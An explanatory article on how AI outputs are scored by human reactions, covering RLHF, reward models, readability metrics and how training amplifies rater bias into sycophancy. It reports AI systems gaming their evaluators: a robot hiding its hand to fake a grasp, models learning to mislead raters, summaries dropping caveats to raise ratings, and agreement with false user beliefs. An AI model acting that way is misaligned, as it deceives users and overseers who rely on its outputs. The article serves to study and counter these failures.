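# Scoring AI outputs by how human readers react to them

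## How a reader's reaction becomes a score

A reaction-based metric is a quality score based on what a reader says or does after seeing an AI system's output. The reaction may be a click on the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, a choice between two anonymous answers on a website, or a person's answers to a quiz that follows an explanation. The reader may be a paid rater, an ordinary user or a volunteer in an experiment. Developers use these scores to compare models, choose which one to release and train the next one.

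Scoring methods rely on human readers because many kinds of quality have no formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is hard to define success in terms of the robot's sensors, but almost anyone can recognise it. However, the score then depends on a person's reaction, so an output can score higher because it is better or because it has more effect on the person scoring it. The difference matters most once a training procedure starts to search for whatever scores well.

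### From one answer to the next version of the model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a clause in a rental contract lets the landlord keep the deposit. The language model behind the chatbot assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. The developer generates two answers. One is a long, confident yes. The other is shorter, quotes the clause and concludes that the outcome depends on a notice period. A rater reads both and clicks on the one she prefers. The record of her choice is called a preference label. It does not include her reasons or whether she checked the contract.

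Training on such clicks directly would take far too many of them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards what scored well. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues, working with simulated robots and Atari games, needed far fewer human judgments because they trained a second network to predict people's choices and used its predictions as scores. Their contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each pair. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of one person's time, while the program accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

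The second network is the reward model. It gives every answer a number, r, and its training adjusts these numbers until they fit the recorded choices under a simple rule, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(reader prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two answers with equal numbers are equally likely to be chosen. If the first answer's number is higher by 1, the rule predicts that readers will choose it about 73% of the time. After training on enough labels, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read, including the chatbot's next attempt at the rental question.

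In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The updated model's answers can then go back to raters to repeat the process. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe for language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which added a preliminary stage where developers train the raw model on examples of questions with good answers so that it responds to questions at all.

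RLHF is now only one of the ways developers train a model after its initial training on text. They also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and AI judges supply many of the labels that people once gave. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

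### True quality, the reader's score and the predicted score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives separate symbols to three quantities in the loop that are often all called "quality."

- **True quality (R\*)** is what the developer wants: the program works, or the answer about the deposit is right. Finding it out is expensive. It may take several experts without a time limit, or a full set of unit tests. A judgement obtained in this way, independently of the reader under study, is a gold label.
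- **The reader's score (R^human)** is what one person reports, usually in a hurry.
- **The predicted score (R^train)** is the reward model's estimate of what such a person would report. In ordinary RLHF, training acts on this number alone.

There are two gaps here, and they cause different problems. When the predicted score differs from the reader's score, the model can drift towards text that only the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes that language models often end up writing nonsense if nothing in training penalises them for moving far from their starting point. This is a nuisance, but anyone who reads the nonsense will reject it, and fresh labels will correct the reward model.

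The gap between the reader's score and true quality is harder to notice because the reader would have to catch their own error. Collecting more labels from equally hurried readers does not close this gap. Casper and colleagues add that developers commonly evaluate a reward model by asking people whether they approve of the resulting outputs. An evaluation done this way misses the same errors as the training.

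The mathematics of the reward model does little to correct mistakes that readers make consistently. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random. Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons. But if readers regularly take a confident tone for knowledge, their mistakes all favor confident answers, and the reward model fits them as it would any other preference.

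### The approval rate and leverage

A short identity makes the problem measurable. Take the simplest kind of score, in which a reader accepts an output as correct or rejects it. Let p be the share of outputs that really are correct, t the share of correct outputs that readers approve, and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that readers accept as correct. The approval rate A is then

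A = p·t + (1−p)·f

Suppose a model is right half the time (p = 0.5), and readers approve 80% of its correct answers (t = 0.8) and 40% of its wrong ones (f = 0.4). The approval rate is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. If the developer improves the model until it is right 60% of the time, approval rises to 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64. If accuracy stays at 50% but the wrong answers become more convincing, so that f rises to 0.6, approval rises to 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. A developer who sees only the approval rate would pick the model with the more convincing wrong answers.

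The comparison slightly favors persuasion because f changed by 0.2 and p by only 0.1, so it is fairer to compare equal steps. Each point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval, here 0.4, because the new correct answer replaces a wrong one that readers might have accepted anyway. Each point on the false positive rate adds 1 − p, here 0.5. Persuasion still raises approval more, and with these values of t and f it does so whenever the model is right less than 60% of the time. Hard tasks are therefore more dangerous, because the model is wrong more often, which makes 1 − p large, and readers find it harder to tell right from wrong, which makes t − f small. If readers cannot tell at all, t equals f and extra accuracy does not raise approval.

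A model that is always right would score 0.80 with these readers, because they reject one correct answer in five. A model that is right only half the time would score higher, at 0.90, if it convinced them of every wrong answer.

Leverage is how much an output can raise its score by changing the reader's reaction while its true quality stays the same. In the identity it is the change in A that remains possible with p held fixed:

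change in A = p·(change in t) + (1−p)·(change in f)

In the example, the wrong answers can still gain 0.30 of approval in this way and the correct answers 0.10. The identity gives the reward for a point of f or a point of p, but not which is easier for training to find. That depends on the model, the task and the readers, and only experiments can settle it. Wen and colleagues, for instance, found that RLHF raised approval substantially while correctness barely changed.

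### Why the model needs no intent

OpenAI's 2017 post also contains an early practical example of leverage. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it from video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The post describes policies that "trick the evaluators", but the behavior can be explained without any intent to deceive. People preferred these clips in comparisons, so the reward model scored them highly and training produced more of them. The researchers fixed the fault by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The robot had been exploiting partial observability, meaning that a reader sees only part of what matters.

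The same thing can happen to text. Suppose a pool of wrong answers is half in a plain style and half in a confident one, and readers accept 40% of the plain answers and 60% of the confident ones. Each round of selection keeps answers in proportion to how often readers accept them. The confident share rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five. Every answer is still wrong, and the procedure involves no representation of a reader and no intent to deceive. A company applies the same kind of selection, without reinforcement learning, when it tests several versions of a chatbot on users and ships the one with the most thumbs-up.

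Biologists have an exact expression for this, the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for the training of language models. Let s measure some trait of an output, such as a confident style, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. If the trait belongs to the output itself, the change in its average level is

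change in average s = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example ω is 1.2 for confident answers and 0.8 for plain ones. The covariance is 0.10, which is exactly the first step from 50% to 60%. Whether the trait caused the high score does not enter into it.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how far the model's answers followed wrong suggestions, a form of sycophancy, or telling readers what they want to hear. When the suggestions in training were right 10% or 25% of the time, this tendency stayed near zero. At 50%, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong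 suggestion, and at both 75% and 90%, two of three did. A model trained without suggestions got 99% of the test questions right, so the model could learn the arithmetic without them.

The experiment used one small model with three runs per condition, and the runs disagreed, so the frequencies mean little. The direction of the effect is still informative because the reward was a perfect gold label with no reader involved. Deference spread merely because it often accompanied correct answers. When a reader supplies the reward, a persuasive habit can spread more directly, by changing the reader's approval. Casper and colleagues describe how the two effects can combine. If the original model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model learns to treat confidence as a sign of quality, and training then adds confidence everywhere.

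How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the others. Under this algorithm, a behaviour spreads at a rate proportional to its share of the sampled answers multiplied by its average relative score. A behaviour that the model never produces therefore cannot spread, however well readers would receive it, and a rare one starts slowly. The report also gives a related equation for the reward itself, which predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, using one constant fitted on a single training run.

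A model could also persuade readers with something closer to intent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model under heavy reinforcement learning will come to track what its grader rewards, because doing so raises its score under almost any reward. The paper examines four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single run without safety training. It cites earlier work on the same run, which found that the model reasoned more about its grader as training went on. A measure with high leverage rewards persuasion whether the model found it by chance or by reasoning, so the distinction matters less to someone designing a measure than it may seem.

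### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Outputs are supposed to affect readers, so influence alone cannot be the fault. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) use a causal diagram to separate appropriate from inappropriate ways of earning reward. A program should earn its reward by changing the state of the world. They count it as inappropriate to act instead on the human, on what the human observes, or on the reward signal itself. The grasping robot is a case of misleading observations. In one of their hypothetical cases, which is closer to conversation, a robot that makes paper clips more easily than pencils asks its supervisor a question worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips".

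This distinction is easy to apply to a robot hand, since the object is either in the hand or it isn't. It is less helpful for text, because an explanation's only purpose is to change what its reader thinks, and a good one changes it a lot. A more useful test is whether the same feature would have worked equally well for a wrong answer.

A clear proof convinces because the reader can follow each step and would notice a false one, so clarity raises t and tends to lower f. A confident tone, a compliment or sheer length can appear in right and wrong answers alike, and can raise both rates. An invented quotation mainly helps answers that have no real quotation to support them. Legitimate influence widens the gap t − f, while illegitimate influence raises approval without widening it. The size of that gap is one way to measure legibility, which is how well a reader can tell from the output itself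 whether it is right or wrong.

Many features are harder to classify. Headings and numbered steps may help one reader find a mistake but only impress another. To find out which happened, someone has to show readers wrong answers with and without the feature and count how many they accept, because inspecting the output can't show its effect on readers.

The test also requires a definition of true quality that does not simply repeat the reader's reaction. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day and receives either a blunt or a warm reply. If the reply is meant to calm the user, relief is a large part of its purpose, and a warm tone that produces relief does not exploit anything. The same tone in the answer about the deposit may lead the tenant to trust a misreading of the contract.

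### What to ask the reader for

A designer can ask a reader for four kinds of feedback. One is a **rating**, where the reader scores a single output on a scale, for example from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Casper and colleagues point out that people calibrate such scales poorly and use them differently.

A **preference** compares outputs, which takes less effort. Some interfaces let the reader mark one answer as slightly or much better, though developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training. A reader may prefer one answer even when both are wrong.

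A **verdict** is a judgement that an output is correct or incorrect. The approval identity applies directly to verdicts if gold labels exist to separate t from f.

A **test answer** is what the reader can state or do after reading, marked against a key. The score leaves out the reader's opinion of the output, which is what flattery and confidence most obviously influence. An output can still score higher by giving the reader the particular answers in the key.

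## Readability formulas and readability ratings

Readability is how easy a text is to read, and it is commonly measured with formulas or ratings. A formula counts features of the text, such as the length of its words. A rating is a reader's report of how easy the text was to read. Only ratings measure readers' reactions, but researchers often use formulas instead because they cost less.

### The Flesch–Kincaid grade

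The best-known formula estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 · (words per sentence) + 11.8 · (syllables per word) − 15.59

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) traces the Flesch-Kincaid formula to the US Navy, which wanted to measure how hard its technical material was to read. Some US states later used the formula to set readability requirements for insurance policies and other legal documents.

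One possible answer to the tenant's question about the deposit is "The landlord may keep the deposit only if the tenant leaves before the notice period ends, because the clause treats an early departure as a breach of contract." This sentence has 28 words and 42 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 10.92 + 17.70 − 15.59 = 13.0, roughly the first year of college.

Deleting the words "only", "if", "before" and "because" and putting full stops in the gaps gives: "The landlord may keep the deposit. The tenant leaves. The notice period ends. The clause treats an early departure as a breach of contract." This version has 24 words, 35 syllables and four sentences, so its grade is 2.34 + 17.21 − 15.59 = 4.0. That is nine grades lower than before, almost entirely because the sentences are shorter. A nine-year-old could read each sentence, but nobody could work out how they fit together, and the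 first now lets the landlord keep the deposit unconditionally.

This is not leverage in the sense used here, because a formula has no reader to influence. Still, the score improved while the text got worse. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues explain in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2026) that the designers of such formulas fitted the coefficients to people's results on comprehension tests. Short sentences were correlated with better understanding in those texts, but that doesn't mean splitting a sentence will make it easier to understand.

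Readability formulas can reward splitting sentences, which becomes a practical problem when the formula is a training target. *Keep it Simple* (2021) describes a simplification model whose simplicity score includes the Flesch–Kincaid grade. The researchers first aimed for a drop of four grades for every text, then took into account how hard the original was, since a paragraph that is already simple needs little change. Such a target limits how much a model can gain by splitting sentences, but it does not distinguish good splits from bad ones.

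### Asking readers

Ratings depend on the question asked. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to read summaries of scientific papers and answer two similar questions on a scale from 1 to 5: "How easy was it for you to read the article?" and "How confident do you feel in your understanding of the article?" Neither question tests whether the reader understood the article. In the first experiment, with 199 readers, a science writer's simplest version scored 0.89 points higher on ease than sentences taken from the paper, and 0.59 points higher on confidence.

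Some researchers ask which of two texts is easier to understand, and others ask which one the reader read faster. *The Fewer Splits are Better* (2023) criticizes most studies of sentence splitting for asking only whether the result looked simpler. Its own study asked people whether splitting made the text more readable, and the results favored fewer splits.

The scale's wording also matters, because readers who see only the numbers 1 to 5 must each decide what a 3 means. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a rating form for summaries of medical records, describes every point in words. For clarity, a 5 means plain, well-structured language that is completely familiar to the target user. These descriptions give raters a common standard, although a rater who is not the target user has to guess what that person finds familiar.

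In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), raters played the part of an educator and judged whether an explanation suited someone with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Three people rated each explanation, and the majority view counted. Explanations by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched their intended level about half the time, compared with 79% for explanations the researchers had picked by hand from the web.

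Asking readers to rate more dimensions may not add much information. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 lay readers rate health summaries on nine dimensions, from simplicity to how well the text suited the reader's own needs. Ratings on nominally distinct dimensions correlated at 0.72 for expert-written summaries and 0.80 for personalized ones, which suggests that readers largely repeated one overall impression. One of the nine dimensions was faithfulness to the source, which Chan and colleagues are careful to call perceived faithfulness.

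Readers also disagree with one another. Two experts who rated generated summaries on several criteria for *Making Science Simple* (2022) reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 on one set of articles and 0.54 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Gruteke Klein and colleagues note that few projects report agreement on readability specifically, and that it was low when researchers measured it.

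### How well formulas match readers

To learn what people respond to when they judge readability, Belem and colleagues returned to 897 of the GPT-4 explanations from *ELI-Why*, each labeled with the education level that a majority of raters had chosen. Two of the researchers classified the reasons raters had written for 90 of these explanations. Vocabulary was the most common reason. But raters also placed a text at high-school or graduate level because its topic is taught at that level, and at elementary level because it used examples or analogies. The Flesch–Kincaid formula measures vocabulary crudely, through syllables, and does not measure topic or the use of examples and analogies.

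They compared 15 popular formulas and simple counts with six metrics based on trained models, using five collections of English texts. They measured how closely each metric's ranking of the texts matched the human labels. Three versions of a language model prompted to judge readability had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6. The Flesch–Kincaid reading-ease score, which combines the same two ratios as the grade, averaged 11.8.

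These rankings only partly reflect readers' ratings, because in two of the five collections the labels were the level a writer had aimed at or the school grade of the material. A model trained to score readability ranked near the bottom, at 21.0, while a related model trained to score how much expertise a text demands averaged 4.2. Belem and colleagues suspect that the readability model put nearly all the texts in the same class because they were clear and grammatical, whereas people were judging depth.

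Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that the Flesch–Kincaid grade was the most popular readability measure for plain-language summaries, which explain research to non-experts. They tested eight formulas against the average ease ratings that August and colleagues had collected for 60 summaries. Flesch–Kincaid correlated with the ratings at 0.16, so it accounts for under 3% of their variation. The best formula, Dale–Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37, and the best language model reached 0.56.

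Sixty summaries of only ten papers is a small sample. A correlation of 0.16 from 60 independent texts would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the exact order of the formulas is uncertain. Individual failures are more persuasive evidence against the formulas. Across ten collections of scientific summaries, Flesch–Kincaid ranked computer-science abstracts written for experts as the second most readable, just behind summaries written for children, partly because it favors acronyms. It rated a medical abstract full of unexplained abbreviations of technical terms at tenth grade, and a children's text on wind power containing words like "electricity" at graduate level.

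Researchers still use readability formulas. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, used seven of them to score one-line summaries of biomedical papers and concluded that summaries written by language models are less readable than the abstracts they summarize. That may be true, but the scores cannot establish it without evidence from readers.

### What eye movements add

Researchers can check both formulas and ratings against what people do as they read. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used recordings of 638 adults, 278 of them non-native speakers of English, reading paragraphs from *Guardian* articles on a screen. Each paragraph had an original version and a version simplified by language teachers. On average, 106 people read each version. A camera recorded how long readers' eyes rested on each word, how many words they skipped and how often they jumped back.

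In most readability studies, a metric can do well merely by detecting the topic, because a text about enzymes is harder than one about football. To remove this problem, the researchers computed how much a metric's score and the eye-tracking measures changed between the two versions of each paragraph, then correlated the two changes.

Simplification made reading faster, by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. But the 20 scoring methods were poor at predicting which paragraphs had gained most, and many correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This was true of the old formulas, two systems sold to schools, and language models including GPT-5. Newer methods did no better than older ones. The traditional formulas looked stronger without the control for topic, so part of their usual success comes from the subject matter.

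Simple properties of words did better, and the best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is given the words before it. A word to which a language model assigns a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend using surprisal more widely to assess readability. It would have its own weakness as a training target, because stock phrases are very predictable and so would score well.

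Eye movements are also an imperfect measure of readability, because they respond to interest and familiarity too. In earlier studies, native speakers could read one version of a text much more easily than another and still answer questions about it no better. The study covers only adults reading English news, but it shows that a method's scores can agree fairly well with people's opinions of a text and still fail to predict how smoothly they read it.

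### Why a text can feel easier than it is

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily the mind handles information. People tend to treat the feeling of ease as evidence about other things. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) gave people texts in plainer or more complicated wording. Readers judged the writers of the complicated versions to be less intelligent, whether the original essay was good or bad. A hard-to-read font had the same effect. But when the text was hard to read for an obvious, irrelevant reason, readers discounted the difficulty and even overcorrected.

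Another well-known fluency result has failed to replicate. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported that people solved trick mathematics problems more often when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. These studies tested careful thinking rather than impressions of an author, so they do not refute the 2006 paper, but they are a good reason not to rely on awkward presentation to make readers more critical.

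More recent work on AI summaries is consistent with Oppenheimer's. Neuroscience News reports a study by Markowitz in which simpler summaries by GPT-4 improved both the public's comprehension and its view of the scientists. But readers have the same feeling of ease when a text does not improve their comprehension.

In August and colleagues' first experiment, readers who knew more about the topic rated the text as easier to read at every level of difficulty. Readers who had never heard of the topic rated the simplest version 1.49 points easier than sentences from the original paper, while the most knowledgeable readers found the two about equally easy. A developer who compares average ratings across different topics or groups of readers may therefore mistake differences in familiarity for differences in readability.

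Omission is a more serious problem because a model can learn to leave information out, and readers who see only the summary can't tell what is missing. The simplest summaries in August and colleagues' first two experiments contained less information than the originals. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments, but some simplifications had replaced technical terms with vaguer phrases. *FactPICO* (2024) found a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in medical summaries by older models.

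A confident tone probably works similarly, although none of these studies isolates its effect. Removing "this depends on the notice period" from the deposit answer shortens it and gives the tenant less to think about. August and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simplified summaries can make people overconfident in their understanding.

Knowing who wrote a text can change how readers score it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred abstracts that a language model had edited over human-written or fully generated ones. Among participants told who had written each abstract, 55% did.

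A false statement can be very easy to read, and a reader who rates it that way is answering correctly. The problem arises when a developer treats the rating as a measure of understanding or overall quality. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' ratings with their understanding. Readers gave generated and human-written summaries similar ratings but understood the generated ones less well. Ratings and understanding can also agree, as they did for the simplified court opinions in *Translating Legalese* (2023).

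### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of texts for the price of a few human ratings, and its ratings usually agree with people's better than a formula's scores do. In their best prompt, Cachola and colleagues asked for a reading-ease score from 1 to 5, told the model to assume an adult reader and forbade it to use readability formulas. The keywords in the models' stated reasons were about background knowledge and explanations of terms, which formulas don't measure.

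Like a reward model, a judge chosen because it agrees with readers' ratings doesn't measure what those ratings leave out. If readers find a summary easier when it omits the limitations, a judge that predicts their ratings perfectly will score it higher for omitting them.

Using a model in place of human readers adds the model's own errors to the ratings. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), a model simulated how patients would rate hospital discharge summaries. For a short summary, its answers clustered on "neither easy nor difficult", while real people used all five options. For a long one, 30% of people chose one of the two least favorable ratings, but the model predicted that nobody would. It therefore overestimated how well people had coped and failed to identify the readers who most needed a simpler text. İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability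 Evaluation*, warn that training on such synthetic feedback risks optimizing a model for a score that no longer reflects real comprehension.

### When a rating is useful, and how gaming shows

A rating is good evidence about the experience of reading. If patients find a leaflet hard to read, it is hard for them, whatever grade a formula assigns, and some will stop reading. Ratings are most informative when the intended readers compare versions with the same content. August and colleagues came close to this in their third experiment by having a model explain difficult details instead of removing them. The simplest summaries grew to about 1,000 words, roughly twice as long as the original extracts, and still helped readers who knew little about the topic.

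Missing content is the most direct sign of gaming. Someone who knows the source can list the conditions, exceptions and limitations that a reader needs, then count how many remain in the output as ratings rise. Limitations need particular attention because readers skip them anyway. In a study by August and colleagues, they made up 25% of the sections that participants never opened.

A second check is whether ratings also rise on questions that the change could not have affected. If shorter sentences also raise perceived faithfulness, readers are probably reporting a general good impression. A formula's two terms can be examined separately. If the grade falls only because there are fewer words per sentence, the drop may reflect nothing more than extra full stops. If a language-model judge's scores keep rising while new human readers notice no improvement, the text is being fitted to the judge.

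## Preference labels and user feedback

Even if paid raters get most comparisons right, a slight lean towards the wrong kind of answer can do harm, because training does not copy their preferences in proportion. When a narrow majority of raters prefers one kind of answer, the trained model may give that kind nearly every time. Feedback from ordinary users adds other problems, which several companies have documented after training on it.

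### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose a tenant writes that she is sure her landlord can't keep her deposit, and she is wrong. The model agrees with her in half its answers and corrects her in the other half. Raters who see one answer of each kind pick the agreeing one 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder.

In the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, only the difference between the two scores matters:

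P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if the odds are 60 to 40 in favor of the agreeing answer, it scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Training then moves the model towards higher scores, but developers also penalize it for drifting far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the combined goal as

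maximize: average r − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gives each answer, π is the trained model's probability, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ. The number β expresses optimization pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty matters. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires r − (1/β) · ln(π/π₀) to have the same value for every answer, and solving for π gives

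π(answer) = π₀(answer) · exp(β · r) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that starts at even odds agrees 60% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters' 60%. With β = 5 the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so it agrees 88% of the time, and with β = 10 it agrees 98% of the time. A model that originally agreed in only 10% of its answers would reach 46% at β = 5.

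This idealized result assumes that training can freely adjust the probability of every answer. Practical algorithms only approximate it. Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to favor high-scoring answers. The model writes N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

### The covariance rule

The same reasoning applies to any trait of an answer, such as its length or its use of flattery. Let g measure the trait and let T be its average among the trained model's answers. When β increases slightly, the formula above changes each answer's probability at the rate π · (r − r̄), where r̄ is the model's current average score. Answers that score above average gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying by g and adding up over all answers gives

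dT/dβ = average of g · (r − r̄) = Cov(g, r)

So a trait grows with optimization pressure at a rate equal to its covariance with reward. The Price equation given earlier expresses the same idea for a single training step.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between answers with the trait and answers without it, where p is the current share of answers with the trait. In the tenant's case, the initial rate is 0.25 × 0.41, or about 0.10, so raising β from 0 to 0.1 adds roughly one percentage point of agreement. By β = 5, the rate drops to 0.04 because few corrections remain. The factor p(1 − p) also explains why a model that almost never endorses a false belief is relatively safe, because training has little to amplify.

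Soubki and colleagues checked this behavior in a miniature model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Although the reward ignored the trait, the trait spread when it was common among good answers and declined when it was common among bad ones.

As optimization pressure (β) increases, agreement can first fall and then rise. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections have a much higher average score. If corrections and agreeing answers are equally likely before training, agreement falls to 30% at β = 1, but rises to 40% at β = 2 and 80% at β = 3, because the exponential weighting increasingly favors the few top-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. A developer who measured sycophancy only after light training could wrongly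 conclude that the reward discourages it.

### Agreement in actual reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added either a wrong answer suggested by the user or a challenge to the model's first reply, asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

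Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection from a model's own answers produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. The gap in average scores predicted the direction of the change, so it is useful to measure before training. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

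Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these results do not mean that reward models generally prefer flattery. The experiment also used answers written to instructions, half of them instructions to endorse the mistake, and a model may answer differently without such instructions.

The gap comes only from pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, because comparing two agreeing answers provides no information about agreement. It depends on the average log-odds across the mixed pairs, so a few lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones, and the percentage of comparisons that the agreeing answer wins is not a reliable guide to the gap. The researchers suspect that the bias is largest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They did not test this, but a developer could do so by having both the prompt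 writers and other raters label the same pairs.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) over the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the tenant's case m₁/m₀ is 1.5⁵, so at β = 5 the penalty is ln 1.5. That cancels the lead exactly and returns agreement to 50%. Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, so it should sacrifice as little as possible of what the rest of the reward teaches. Calculating λ for every prompt would be too expensive, and the paper also derives a version with one penalty for all of them.

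The correction only keeps sycophancy at the original model's level. It also requires a detector that recognizes agreement, including agreement by tone or selective emphasis, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. The developer also needs gold labels for the prompts to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

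### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so a raw preference for it is weak evidence of a problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needs correction or qualification. They used a language model to judge how valid each user's claim was and how far the answer endorsed it. The model's judgments matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test cases.

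They applied this grader to three public collections of preference labels. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid crowdworkers, who acted as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a website that compares models. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
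|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

These gaps are modest, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues say. But excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, almost the same as the 60% in the tenant's example. In Community Alignment, they chose it 52% of the time. A modest gap in the labels could still have a large effect after training, although much of this agreement was justified.

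The gap varied by type of claim. When users made valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When they made invalid claims about morality or their relationships with other people, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for unjustified agreement therefore depends heavily on the raters and their task. Preferring justified agreement also carries a risk, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. The researchers suggest checking the balance of claims before training and reweighting the data where necessary. They did not train models on the three datasets, so the size of any resulting effect is unknown.

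Replacing raters with an AI judge can introduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. The researchers chose 20 admirable qualities that were likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write grading criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small model trained to satisfy such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasized the opposite quality. The difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the effect went in both directions.

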